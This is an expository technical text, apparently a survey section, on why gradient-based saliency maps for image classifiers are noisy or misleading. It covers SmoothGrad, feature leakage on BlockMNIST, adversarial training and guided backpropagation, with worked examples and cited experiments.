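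On photographs, Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. They recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range between the image's darkest and brightest values, though the best level varied from image to image. Bacha and George (2025) still use 10% noise and 50 copies in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. Among 200 random images, Smilkov and colleagues found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the raw gradient or integrated gradients, especially for objects on a plain background. But they judged this by eye, and in ROAR, SmoothGrad did worse than the raw gradient.

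VarGrad's success in ROAR also suggests that the fluctuations carry information. VarGrad measures the variance that SmoothGrad tries to average away, which is zero everywhere for a linear model. If the fluctuations were only noise, their size should be a poor guide to which pixels matter. VarGrad's compact masks may explain some of its advantage, but the gradient may also fluctuate most where the network is responding to something.

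### Irrelevant features that pass through the network

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, objected that nobody had rigorously tested the fluctuation explanation, and proposed a different one. When units respond to a patch of background, their ReLUs are active even if the patch doesn't help the classification, so gradient flows back through them and the background appears in the saliency map.

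To test this, they replaced the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10 × 10 patch of random pixels and trained a network on the result. The patch contained no information about the class, and test accuracy hardly changed, but the saliency maps were still bright in the patch.

This experiment helps distinguish the two explanations. Averaging over noisy copies should remove most of the brightness if it came from slopes that fluctuate around zero, but should preserve it if it came from features that the network passes on. SmoothGrad still gave the patch a considerable share of the attribution, as did every other method tested except Kim and colleagues' own and DeepLIFT.

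However, the bright patch may correctly show what the network is sensitive to, even though the patch does not distinguish the classes in the data. Because the patch never varied during training, training did not penalize the network for responding to changes in it, and the network's output might really change if the patch did.

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues erased activations inside the network for 100 images, either on the object or on the background. Erasing object activations lowered the winning class's lead much more than erasing background activations. Yet the network seemed to pass on background features about as often as object features. The researchers judged this by looking at the activations and left counting the features to later work.

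Their remedy, RectGrad, lets the backward signal through a unit only if the unit's activation times its gradient is above a threshold, typically the 98th percentile of its layer. It then multiplies the result by the input. The maps are much cleaner, but that doesn't confirm the diagnosis, since deleting most of the signal would clean up a map regardless of what caused the noise. RectGrad also scored only slightly better than gradient × input in ROAR on CIFAR-10 (0.5385 against 0.5408, where lower is better).

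Because of this multiplication, RectGrad, like gradient × input, gives a score of zero to any pixel whose value is zero. Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, put a black square on half of 4,000 photographs and trained a network that detected the square with 99.8% accuracy. RectGrad gave every pixel in the square a score of zero, because black was stored as zero. Without the final multiplication, the map highlighted the square. Brocki and Chung add that a noisy map might be accurate if the network relies on a few scattered pixels.

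### Pooling and strided convolution

Some of the grain in a saliency map comes from how convolutional networks shrink an image. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block. If a gradient of 8 reaches a 2 × 2 block, the pixel with the largest value gets all 8 and the other three get nothing. Average-pooling would give each of the four pixels 2.

Strided convolution, in which a filter moves more than one pixel at a time, also leaves a pattern in the gradient. Suppose a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time along a row. Every second pixel then falls under two filter positions, and the pixels between them fall under only one. If the weights and backward signals are all equal, the gradient along the row alternates in a 2 to 1 ratio, whatever the picture shows.

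Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured this with Fourier analysis, which splits a map into coarse and fine patterns. In ResNet50, the share of fine patterns in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling layer on the way back to the input. The same happened in an untrained network, so these fine patterns can't reflect anything the network has learned. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling greatly reduced them. In VGG16, max-pooling that moved one pixel at a time added fewer fine patterns than max-pooling that moved two, and moving four made little further difference.

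They then filtered the fine patterns out of the gradient, choosing the cut-off that gave the best results on a separate set of images. Their main measure, faithfulness, is higher when the class probability rises quickly as a map's top pixels are inserted and falls quickly as they are deleted. Filtering raised faithfulness from 0.18 to 0.28 for the raw gradient and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad, so averaging had left behind many fine patterns that the filter could remove. That makes sense for strided convolution, which produces the same pattern in every noisy copy, so averaging doesn't cancel it.

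Blurring alone can improve a ROAR score, so these gains need checking. Muzellec and colleagues found that smooth blobs placed at random had a faithfulness score of −0.018, compared with 0.041 for the same pixels scattered. Smoothness alone therefore did not improve faithfulness, although it might still help a map that is already roughly in the right place. On a second measure, which compares attributions with the effect of removing random sets of pixels, filtering made almost no difference (0.40 before and 0.39 after).

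### Changing only the ReLU

A direct test of the fluctuation account is to make the network itself smoother. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, trained plain convolutional networks that differed only in their nonlinearity. They replaced ReLU with softplus,

(1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)),

which rounds off the corner at zero and approaches ReLU as β grows. All the networks trained on a dataset stopped at the same accuracy. On four combinations of dataset and image size, with ten runs each, the maps became grainier on average as β rose.

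This result favours fluctuating gradients as an explanation for grainy maps. Softplus produced smoother maps than ReLU, even though it should let through at least as many irrelevant features, because its slope is positive everywhere and it never blocks a signal completely.

The table lists the maps' average spatial frequency, which measures how grainy they are, in units of one ten-thousandth. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

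| Network and dataset | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network with ReLU, Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 |
| Plain network with softplus (β = 0.9), Imagenette | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 |

SmoothGrad had little noise left to remove once the network was smooth. It also did almost nothing for the vision transformer, so it may mainly help an older kind of network. ReLU also matters less in transformers. Contrary to the theory, a version with ReLU gave slightly smoother maps than one with GELU, a rounded alternative.

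The same experiments weaken the case that shattered gradients cause the grain. If shattering were the main cause, depth and skip connections should have mattered most. Depth had little effect and skip connections only a slight one, while batch normalisation increased the grain considerably. Adding noise during training also made a negligible difference, although Smilkov and colleagues had found by eye that it made maps cleaner.

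The patch test measures whether a map is bright in the wrong place, while the softplus test measures whether it is grainy. These faults are different because a perfectly smooth map can still be bright on the wrong object. Sharp corners and pooling seem to explain much of the grain in convolutional networks, but irrelevant features better explain false alarms that remain after averaging. Repeating the patch test on the softplus networks would show how far the two causes overlap.

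### The smoothed function

The average gradient over all possible noise is exactly the gradient of the average score over that noise. SmoothGrad therefore describes this smoothed score function, not the network that made the prediction. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a 2024 review, reports an earlier conclusion that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient at all. This is true in a narrow sense for a fixed set of noisy copies, because the average gradient still jumps whenever one copy crosses a boundary between linear pieces of the network, though the jumps get smaller as the number of copies grows.

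Mehrpanah and colleagues call the difference between the gradients of the two functions the explanation gap, and estimate it from the change in the map's average frequency. By this definition, the raw gradient always has a gap of zero, even when it misses the object that decided the class. The gap measures how far a method departs from the network's local slope, but not whether the method finds the right features.

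The noise level σ also determines which features stand out. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, split the score into waves along each pixel's value. Taking the gradient multiplies a wave of frequency ω by ω, which favours fast waves. Averaging multiplies it by exp(−σ²ω²/2), which suppresses them. The product is largest at ω = 1/σ, so each noise level favours a particular frequency. If the score depends on one pixel through fast waves and on another through slow ones, the first pixel can be brighter at low noise and the second at high noise. They prove that SmoothGrad-Squared maps can contradict each other in this way, and propose either choosing σ by a fixed rule or averaging over many noise levels. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, also criticise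 setting σ by hand, because it leaves some of the noise in the map.

SmoothGrad cannot restore a feature at any noise level in the usual range if the feature's gradient is zero across the whole neighbourhood. The saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has zero slope wherever x is above 1, including at x = 2. If inputs range from 0 to 2, 10% noise means σ = 0.2, and a noisy copy of x = 2 reaches the sloping part only if its noise is at least five standard deviations below zero. That happens about three times in ten million, so SmoothGrad gives x a score of practically zero, as the raw gradient does. With σ = 1 the score would be 0.16, but that requires 50% noise, far above the level at which Smilkov and colleagues still found the structure of a photograph intact.

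## Feature leakage: highlighting where the evidence could have been

Averaging over noisy copies of an image doesn't help when the gradient is consistently large in the wrong part of the image, as it was on the random patch in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Shah and colleagues studied a related error and isolated a cause. If the evidence for a class appears in different places in different images, the saliency map for one image can highlight both where the evidence is in that image and where it is in others. They call this feature leakage.

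### BlockMNIST

Shah and colleagues built each BlockMNIST image from two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, stacked vertically in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, which is the image's class. The other contains a square patch of straight and slanted lines unrelated to the class. This design imitates photographs, in which objects appear in different positions and backgrounds contain edges and other simple patterns that also occur in objects.

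They trained a ResNet18 and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network in which every unit receives input from the whole layer below. Both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Setting every pixel in the patch's block to zero left the predicted class the same on almost every image, so both networks were classifying by the digit. Yet their raw gradient maps were bright in both blocks. The same thing happened when the classes were the digits 2 and 4, 3 and 7, or all ten digits.

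In a second version of the dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, the digit is always in the upper block. Maps for networks trained on these images were bright on the digit and dark on the patch. The digits, the patch and the architectures were the same as before, so the bright patch in the original maps must be related to the digit's changing position. Shah and colleagues also rejected the idea that the faulty maps were left over from the random initial weights, because the gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before it and uncorrelated with them.

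A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, but position can still affect a ResNet's output because its late units take in a large part of the image and can use the borders to tell top from bottom. Networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top classified every test image of that kind correctly, but only about 55% of images with the digit at the bottom, where guessing would give 50%. A network therefore learns to recognise digits in the positions where they appear during training, and in BlockMNIST they appear at both the top and the bottom.

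Under the data standard, as Wilming and colleagues state it, this false alarm isn't an error. The pixels of the upper block depend on the label over the whole dataset, because half of the images have their digit there. Those pixels may therefore count as important even in an image whose digit is at the bottom. To call the bright patch an error, we have to ask which part of this particular image contains the evidence.

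### Five other attribution methods

Leakage also occurs with methods other than the raw gradient. Shah and colleagues computed maps with integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score among the units of each layer, working back to the pixels. On BlockMNIST, all five highlighted the patch as well as the digit. On BlockMNIST-Top, they highlighted only the digit, except that LRP on the ResNet18 still highlighted the patch. On some ordinary BlockMNIST images, LRP on that network highlighted only the patch.

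The result for occlusion is surprising, because removing the whole patch hardly ever changed the predicted class. But if the digit gives its class a large lead, the patch can change the score a good deal, in either direction, without reversing that lead. Some of the brightness on the patch may therefore reflect a real effect on the score, even though the patch does not determine the predicted class.

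### A sum over ten coordinates

A very small dataset shows how leakage can arise in a classifier that makes no errors. Each input has ten coordinates. One of the first five, chosen at random, contains the label, which is +1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. The last five coordinates are always zero. An input of the positive class might be

x = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The sum of the first five coordinates, S = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅, always equals the label, so its sign classifies every input correctly. Its gradient is 1 for each of the first five coordinates and 0 for the rest, whatever the input. A saliency map for x would show five equally bright coordinates, although only x₃ contains evidence. The last five are correctly dark, since they never contain evidence.

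Shah and colleagues trained three kinds of model on this dataset, and all three classified it perfectly. A linear model has the same gradient for every input, so it could not have singled out x₃. An MLP with 10,000 hidden units could have, but it also gave equal weight to all five coordinates. Only an adversarially trained MLP highlighted the coordinate that contained the label.

Gradient × input solves the problem here. It gives 1 × 1 = 1 for x₃ and 1 × 0 = 0 for the four empty positions. But this works only because the empty positions contain zeros, and the patch in BlockMNIST is not blank. Suppose each empty position among the first five contains 0.2 instead. The classifier S = x₁ + … + x₅ − 0.8 is then still equal to the label on every input. For the first five coordinates of the example, gradient × input now gives

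(0.2, 0.2, 1, 0.2, 0.2).

The four empty positions together get 0.8, almost as much as the evidence. Setting them all to zero would lower the score from 1 to 0.2 without changing the predicted class, much as blanking the patch leaves the class unchanged in BlockMNIST. If the empty positions contained 2 (with the constant in S changed to −8), each would get a higher score than x₃.

Measuring contributions from 0.2 instead of zero would make them correct again, with 0.8 for x₃ and nothing for the others. This requires knowing what an empty position looks like, which is easy for this dataset but hard for a photograph.

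### The leakage theorem

Shah and colleagues prove that equal gradients are what one should expect from a certain kind of training, under the following assumptions:

- An input consists of d blocks of numbers. One block, chosen at random from the first d/2, contains a fixed pattern multiplied by the label.
- Every block also contains random noise, whose size is at most η times that of the pattern, with η below 1/(10d).
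- The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs, in the limit of infinitely many units, and training adjusts both layers.
- Gradient descent converges. By an earlier result of Chizat and Bach, it then reaches a max-margin classifier, which is one that makes the score of its least certain example as large as possible for weights of a fixed total size.

The theorem states that there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient, at every input, has the same non-zero size on each of the first d/2 blocks and is exactly zero on the others. (The gradient is that of the training loss, which for two classes is a multiple of the gradient of the score.)

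For the ten coordinates, the classifier in the proof needs only two different hidden units. Up to a constant factor it computes

ReLU(1 + s) − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of the first five coordinates.

Between s = −1 and s = 1, both units are on and the result is 2s. Although it could have computed something much more complicated, the network ended up computing the plain sum because one unit covering all five positions makes better use of a limited total weight than five units covering one each.

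The theorem shows only that one max-margin classifier leaks, and it doesn't cover networks that are still far from convergence. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, fill part of this gap for a similar dataset. Their inputs come from k clusters with orthogonal centres, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. They prove that after a finite number of training steps, every hidden unit for the positive class has weights close to an equally weighted sum of all the positive centres. The gradient for an input from one cluster therefore also contains the centres of the other clusters in its class.

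Their proof keeps the output weights fixed and needs inputs with a very large number of dimensions (on the order of k¹⁰). They also study robustness, not saliency maps, so applying the result to maps is an inference. But an experiment on photographs gave a similar result. They retrained the last two layers of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 to separate five of the classes from the other five. Each unit's weights were about equally similar to the average features of all five classes on its side. When they trained the same layers with all ten labels, the weights for each class mostly matched that class alone.

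Li and colleagues prove that a network trained to predict the cluster, and not just the class, learns each cluster's centre separately. If leakage works the same way, adding the digit's position to the labels ("0 at the top", "0 at the bottom") should reduce it on BlockMNIST.

### What would happen if something changed

One can object that the gradient is correct in all of these cases. It measures where a small change would alter the score, and a stroke drawn in the patch's block presumably would alter it, because the network has learned that digits occur there. In the ten-coordinate example, setting the first position of x to −0.5 lowers the sum from 1 to 0.5, as the gradient predicts.

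The objection gets stronger if we ask what an ideal classifier would do. Add a little Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the ten coordinates. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the positive class are then

ln Σⱼ exp(xⱼ/σ²) − ln Σⱼ exp(−xⱼ/σ²), with both sums over the first five coordinates.

If σ is small, the gradient at x is proportional to (¼, ¼, 1, ¼, ¼) on these coordinates. The ideal classifier is most sensitive to the coordinate that contains the evidence, but it is also sensitive to the empty ones, because a negative value in any of them would be evidence for the negative class. Some leakage is therefore a correct response to the data rather than a defect of training.

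Shah and colleagues reply that this reading seems natural in hindsight but is misleading, because people use attribution methods to find the regions of the given image that mattered most for the prediction. Someone who sees the patch highlighted will conclude that it was important for that prediction.

The reply seems right about how people use these maps, and the objection about what the derivative means. In practice, a user can't tell from the map alone whether a block is bright because it contains the digit or because it might have contained one. A user who knew about leakage could still blank out each bright region and run the network again, as Sundararajan and colleagues did with the area around the reflex camera. That case may itself be an example of leakage, since cameras in other photographs will often be further left or higher up, but nobody has tested this.

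Leakage explains some failures better than others. It highlights places without evidence but doesn't remove the gradient from the real evidence, which looks dimmer only relative to the whole map because so many other places are also bright. In the ten-coordinate example, x₃ gets a fifth of the total brightness, and with a hundred possible positions it would get a hundredth. Shah and colleagues also offer leakage as an explanation for their DiffROAR results, but it can't easily account for the negative values on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10. A map that is equally bright wherever evidence can occur would still do slightly better than chance, because its darkest pixels would be those that never contain evidence.

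### Adversarially trained networks

The MLP that highlighted only the correct coordinate was trained adversarially, on deliberately altered inputs. Each training step first searches for the small change to an image that increases the loss most, then updates the weights using the altered image. A limit applies either to how much any single pixel may change or to the Euclidean length of the whole change.

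On BlockMNIST, this removed the leakage. Shah and colleagues trained a ResNet18 and an MLP with a limit on Euclidean length, and the raw gradient maps of both were bright on the digit and dark on the patch. Accuracy remained at 99.99%. The other attribution methods also stopped leaking, again except for LRP on the ResNet18.

These networks also did much better on DiffROAR, which compares how well new networks learn from a map's brightest pixels and from its darkest. On SVHN, with 10% of the pixels kept, they scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the normally trained network. With three other convolutional architectures and 20% of the pixels kept, normal training gave scores of about −5, 2 and 1 points, while adversarial training with a limit of 6/255 per pixel gave about 15. A larger limit led to a higher score on all four main datasets. The object-shaped gaps that can distort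 DiffROAR would lower the score of a map that outlines the object well, so they are unlikely to explain this improvement.

### Why robustness reduces leakage

The sum classifier is easy to fool because an attacker can add false evidence at every position where evidence could have been. For example, lowering each of the first five coordinates by 0.2 brings S from 1 to 0.

A more robust classifier ignores small values. Consider

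R = Σᵢ [ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1)], with the sum over the first five coordinates.

A coordinate between −⅓ and ⅓ switches off both of its units and has no effect on the score. At x, the score is 2 and the gradient is 3 for x₃ and zero everywhere else, so the leakage is gone. An attacker now has to change every coordinate by 0.4 to bring the score to zero. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change, the attacker needs a length of 0.67, compared with 0.45 for the sum.

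Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads to exactly this classifier when the limit is close to 0.5 per coordinate. The conjecture can't be quite right, because R fails at 0.4 and a version that ignored values up to ½ would do better. But any such threshold gives a gradient on x₃ alone. Their trained networks also fit the general idea. Units that responded mainly to one coordinate had the most influence on the output, and most units had a negative constant, like the −1 in R, which keeps them off for small inputs.

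The same reasoning applies to larger networks through the size of the gradient. If g is the gradient of the loss and an attacker may change each pixel by up to ε, the most the loss can rise is, to first order,

ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

Training on the worst change is therefore roughly the same as normal training with a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradients. If the change is limited by its Euclidean length, the penalty is on the length of g instead. Both penalties grow with the network's sensitivity to each pixel, so training reduces that sensitivity wherever doing so doesn't increase the network's errors.

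*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) develops this argument for the squared length of the gradient. It splits the gradient into a part along directions in which real images vary and a part along all other directions. Only reducing the first part makes it harder to fit the labels, so training should reduce the second part first. ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 with three different methods behaved this way. As the penalty increased, the output at first became less sensitive only to changes along the other directions. Later it also became less sensitive to changes along the directions in which real images vary, and at that point accuracy fell steeply.

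They also tested ResNet18 on MNIST digits with a letter A added as a distractor. Even the normally trained network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the adversarially trained one. Srinivas and colleagues go further and state as a theorem that the gradient of an ideal classifier lies only on the parts of the image that are informative about the class. This seems too strong when the evidence changes position, since the ideal classifier for the noisy ten-coordinate data keeps a quarter of its peak sensitivity at each empty position. They also point out that in a dataset with many diverse classes, the background may be informative everywhere, in which case even an ideal map would have no dark regions.

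### Sparse maps

Maps from adversarially trained networks are usually sparse, with a few bright pixels on a dark background. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the penalty on the sum of absolute gradients. Statisticians have long used such a penalty on the weights of linear models because it sets many weights to exactly zero, while a penalty on Euclidean length only shrinks them.

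Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and two classes. They let the numbers of training examples and hidden units grow without bound while the attacker's limit ε and the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shrink to zero at matching rates. The trained networks then approach a classifier that, among those with the highest possible accuracy, minimizes the average sum of absolute gradients plus a measure of the function's complexity. Adversarial training thus breaks ties between equally accurate classifiers, such as the sum S and the thresholded R on the ten-coordinate data.

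The theorem covers a variant of adversarial training that matches the usual method only for certain simple losses, and it doesn't extend to deep networks. Experiments suggest that the effect is more general. In ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50s on ImageNet, the gradients became smaller and sparser as ε grew, even at small values of ε that hardly affected accuracy.

Sparsity can't be the only reason leakage disappears, though. In Lunk and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training with a limit on Euclidean length did not make the maps sparser, yet the BlockMNIST networks that stopped leaking were trained with this kind of limit. They had to become insensitive to faint marks in the wrong block, and R shows that this helps under either limit. A sparse map can also be bright in the wrong place, so sparsity alone is no evidence that a map has found the right pixels.

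### Costs in accuracy and stability

Adversarial training made networks robust on BlockMNIST without lowering their accuracy, but on more difficult images it usually does lower accuracy. Shah and colleagues report lower accuracy on unaltered test images for their adversarially trained networks. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi give figures for three datasets in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026). They also tested a network with a smoothing block added after its first stage. The block blurs each channel of the activations, mixes the blurred channels and adds the result to the originals, which should dampen the rapid fluctuations that make gradients unstable. The table gives percentage accuracy on unaltered images and the ROAD scores of the raw gradient maps, where a higher score is better.

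| Measure and dataset | Normal training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion MNIST | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| Accuracy, Imagenette | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| ROAD, Fashion MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| ROAD, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ROAD, Imagenette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 10 to 26 percentage points and hardly changed how well the raw gradient ranked pixels under ROAD. This result is much less favourable than DiffROAR's. The two tests differ in several ways, including that ROAD doesn't retrain the network, so it is hard to say which is more reliable. Smoothing raised the ROAD score on Imagenette, but blurred maps tend to do better on ROAD anyway, and the smoothing block may have produced blurrier maps.

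Bhusal and colleagues also found that adversarial training made maps more stable when they added noise to the image, but less stable relative to the output, meaning the map could change noticeably while the logits barely changed. Smoothing partly restored this stability for the raw gradient on all three datasets, though only very slightly on CIFAR-10.

They also showed raw gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated from 1 to 5 how far each map gave them enough information to understand the decision. The averages were 2.08 for normal training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. When shown three maps for the same image, 58% chose the one with smoothing as the most comprehensible. Several found the purely adversarial maps sharper but incomplete. These ratings show which maps people find convincing, but the students could not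 know which pixels the networks had used.

The loss of accuracy depends on the level of robustness. Lunk and colleagues saw sparser gradients with almost no loss at a small ε, and Srinivas and colleagues found that the maps looked most natural at a moderate level of robustness, before accuracy collapsed. It may therefore be possible to get much of the benefit with little loss of accuracy, but researchers have to find the right level for each dataset.

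### Explaining a different network

Even when adversarial training barely reduces accuracy, it replaces the network that needed explaining. If a hospital wants to know why its existing classifier flagged an X-ray, a map from a newly trained robust classifier explains the new classifier's decision, which may have relied on other evidence to reach the same label. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect such differences. For a small convolutional network and data with two kinds of features, it proves that normal training mainly learns the features that small changes can easily disturb, while adversarial training suppresses these and strengthens the robust ones.

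This is not an objection for someone who hasn't chosen a network yet. It may be reasonable to accept slightly lower accuracy, by a few points, for a network whose gradients are easier to interpret, provided that the same network makes the decisions.

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, try to stay closer to the original network. They argue that attributions highlight uninformative regions because removing those regions changes the network's output. Their method, DiET, starts from a copy of the existing network and alternates between two steps. It looks for the smallest part of each image that keeps the output about the same when the rest is replaced, then adjusts the copy so that replacing the rest changes the output less. Throughout, it penalises the copy for giving different outputs from the original. They report that the resulting networks closely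 match the originals and that their attributions match the known evidence in partly artificial images.

However, two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways. On the ten-coordinate data, R always equals 2S, so a network that computed S and a copy that computed ½R would give identical outputs on every input in the dataset. The copy's map would show only one bright coordinate, while the original would still be sensitive to five, and its map would show all five.

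## Guided backpropagation: clearer pictures without the missing evidence

Unlike adversarial training, which improves the map by changing the network, guided backpropagation changes only the backward pass. Its maps are much sharper than raw gradient maps and often show an animal's outline, eyes and ears where the raw gradient shows scattered dots. But they can still leave out evidence for the class, and changing the backward pass creates errors that the raw gradient doesn't make.

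### Three rules at a ReLU

The method grew out of the deconvolutional network, which Zeiler and Fergus used to see what makes a particular unit respond. It runs the network in reverse, from that unit's activation down to an image. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, pointed out that this amounts to ordinary backpropagation with a different rule at each ReLU. Suppose a ReLU received the input z on the forward pass, and the signal r reaches it from above on the backward pass. The three methods differ only in when they pass r on:

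| Method | Passes r on if | z = 3, r = 2 | z = 3, r = −2 | z = −3, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | z > 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Deconvolutional network | r > 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and r > 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A negative r means that the unit lowers the score being explained. Springenberg and colleagues designed the guided rule to stop the signals of such units from flowing back to the image. They tested it on an ImageNet classifier they had trained without max-pooling. Judging by eye, they found that guided backpropagation gave sharp images for the higher layers, while the deconvolutional network gave no recognisable ones. They also noted that neither method computes a true gradient, so a small change to a bright pixel may not alter the score.

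### What the rule loses and what it adds

The small network from the discussion of saturation shows how guided backpropagation can miss inputs that raise the score. The network computes h = ReLU(1 − a − b) and then y = 1 − h. At a = b = 0.2, the ReLU is on, y is 0.4, and the raw gradient is (1, 1). In the backward pass, the gradient reaching the ReLU is −1 because y falls as h rises, and the weights of −1 below the ReLU turn it into +1 for both inputs. Guided backpropagation sets the incoming gradient of −1 to zero at the ReLU, so its map is (0, 0), although increasing either input would raise y.

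At a = b = 1, the ReLU is off and both methods give (0, 0). Guided backpropagation therefore does not fix saturation, and it also misses features that the raw gradient shows.

According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a pixel stands out in guided backpropagation only if at least one path from it to the output has every ReLU active and every derivative positive. Evidence that supports a class by suppressing a unit that counts against it has no such path. For example, if a unit responds to bare skin and counts against "dog", fur supports "dog" by keeping that unit inactive, but guided backpropagation doesn't show this support.

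Dropping negative signals can also produce false alarms, because it removes terms that should have cancelled. Take

S = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂)

at the input (1, 1). As long as both inputs are positive, S equals x₁, so x₂ makes no difference, and the raw gradient is correctly (1, 0). Guided backpropagation deletes the negative signal at the second ReLU and returns (1, 1). Setting x₂ to zero leaves the score at 1, so the highlight on x₂ is wrong by the network standard.

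### Randomising weights and labels

These examples don't show how the method behaves in a large classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, based on the requirement that a map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed.

The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random values, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down until nothing learned is left. After each step, one compares the new map of an image with the original. A variant randomises only one layer at a time and leaves the others trained. Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, which they randomised in 17 steps, and smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

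The other test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Raw gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, and Grad-CAM also passed. Guided backpropagation maps did not change, however many layers had random weights. They did change with shuffled labels, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a person could have mistaken one for a sensible explanation. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no information from any network, and found them strikingly similar.

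With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of Inception were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the ranking by signed score lost all resemblance to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply by the input, and an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also trace the persistent structure to this multiplication, and they found that the conclusions for images do not directly apply to text.

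Part of the result for guided backpropagation came from a bug. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed that an error in Adebayo and colleagues' code kept the guided maps identical even when the early layers were random. With their own code, Sixt and colleagues still found that the maps of VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, stayed the same when its last layer was randomised. Guided maps therefore depend on a network's early layers but hardly at all on its late ones, which is still a problem because the late layers decide between the classes.

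### How guided backpropagation copies the image

A network that has learned nothing can produce a recognisable guided map, and a small example shows why. Let an image patch consist of two numbers, p = (1, 0), and let the filters be (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter occurs twice, with a weight of +1 in the score for one copy and −1 for the other. The two copies always cancel, so the score is zero for every patch and the raw gradient is (0, 0).

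For this patch, the ReLUs of (1, 1) and (1, −1) are on, because only these filters have a positive product with p. Guided backpropagation keeps the copies with weight +1 and adds them up:

(1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0).

The result is the patch p, twice as bright. The forward ReLU keeps only the filters that have a positive dot product with p, and the guided rule removes the negative terms that would have cancelled them. The average of the remaining filters therefore points towards p.

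In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) prove that, for a network with one convolutional layer, one fully connected layer and random Gaussian weights, the guided map approximates the input image whichever class is chosen, given enough filters, while the raw gradient is random noise. The deconvolutional network method also gives noise, unless the network being visualized contains max-pooling. Max-pooling mostly selects active units, so it has a similar effect to the condition z > 0, which the deconvolutional method lacks.

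The number of filters needed depends on the size of the patch. For patches of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. This explains why convolutional networks, whose filters each see a small patch, give such clear pictures. In the team's experiments, a random convolutional network with 64 filters reproduced a photograph of a cat better than a fully connected one with 70,000 hidden units, even though the fully connected network was given a smaller version of the photograph.

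Training changes what gets copied because many first-layer filters in a trained network respond to edges. Patches without edges drop out, and later convolutional layers filter out more of the background. Nie and colleagues therefore call this partial recovery. Their argument for trained networks is less rigorous than the theorem and depends partly on measurements in VGG-16. The units in its first fully connected layer have similarly distributed weights, so they infer that these units have nearly the same guided maps. With the negative signals removed, the map for any class is a sum of these near-identical maps, so choosing another class hardly changes the picture.

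Three experiments on VGG-16 support this account:

- For 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they picked two classes at random and measured the distance between the two maps. On average it was much larger for the raw gradient than for guided backpropagation.
- They altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The raw gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided map stayed almost the same.
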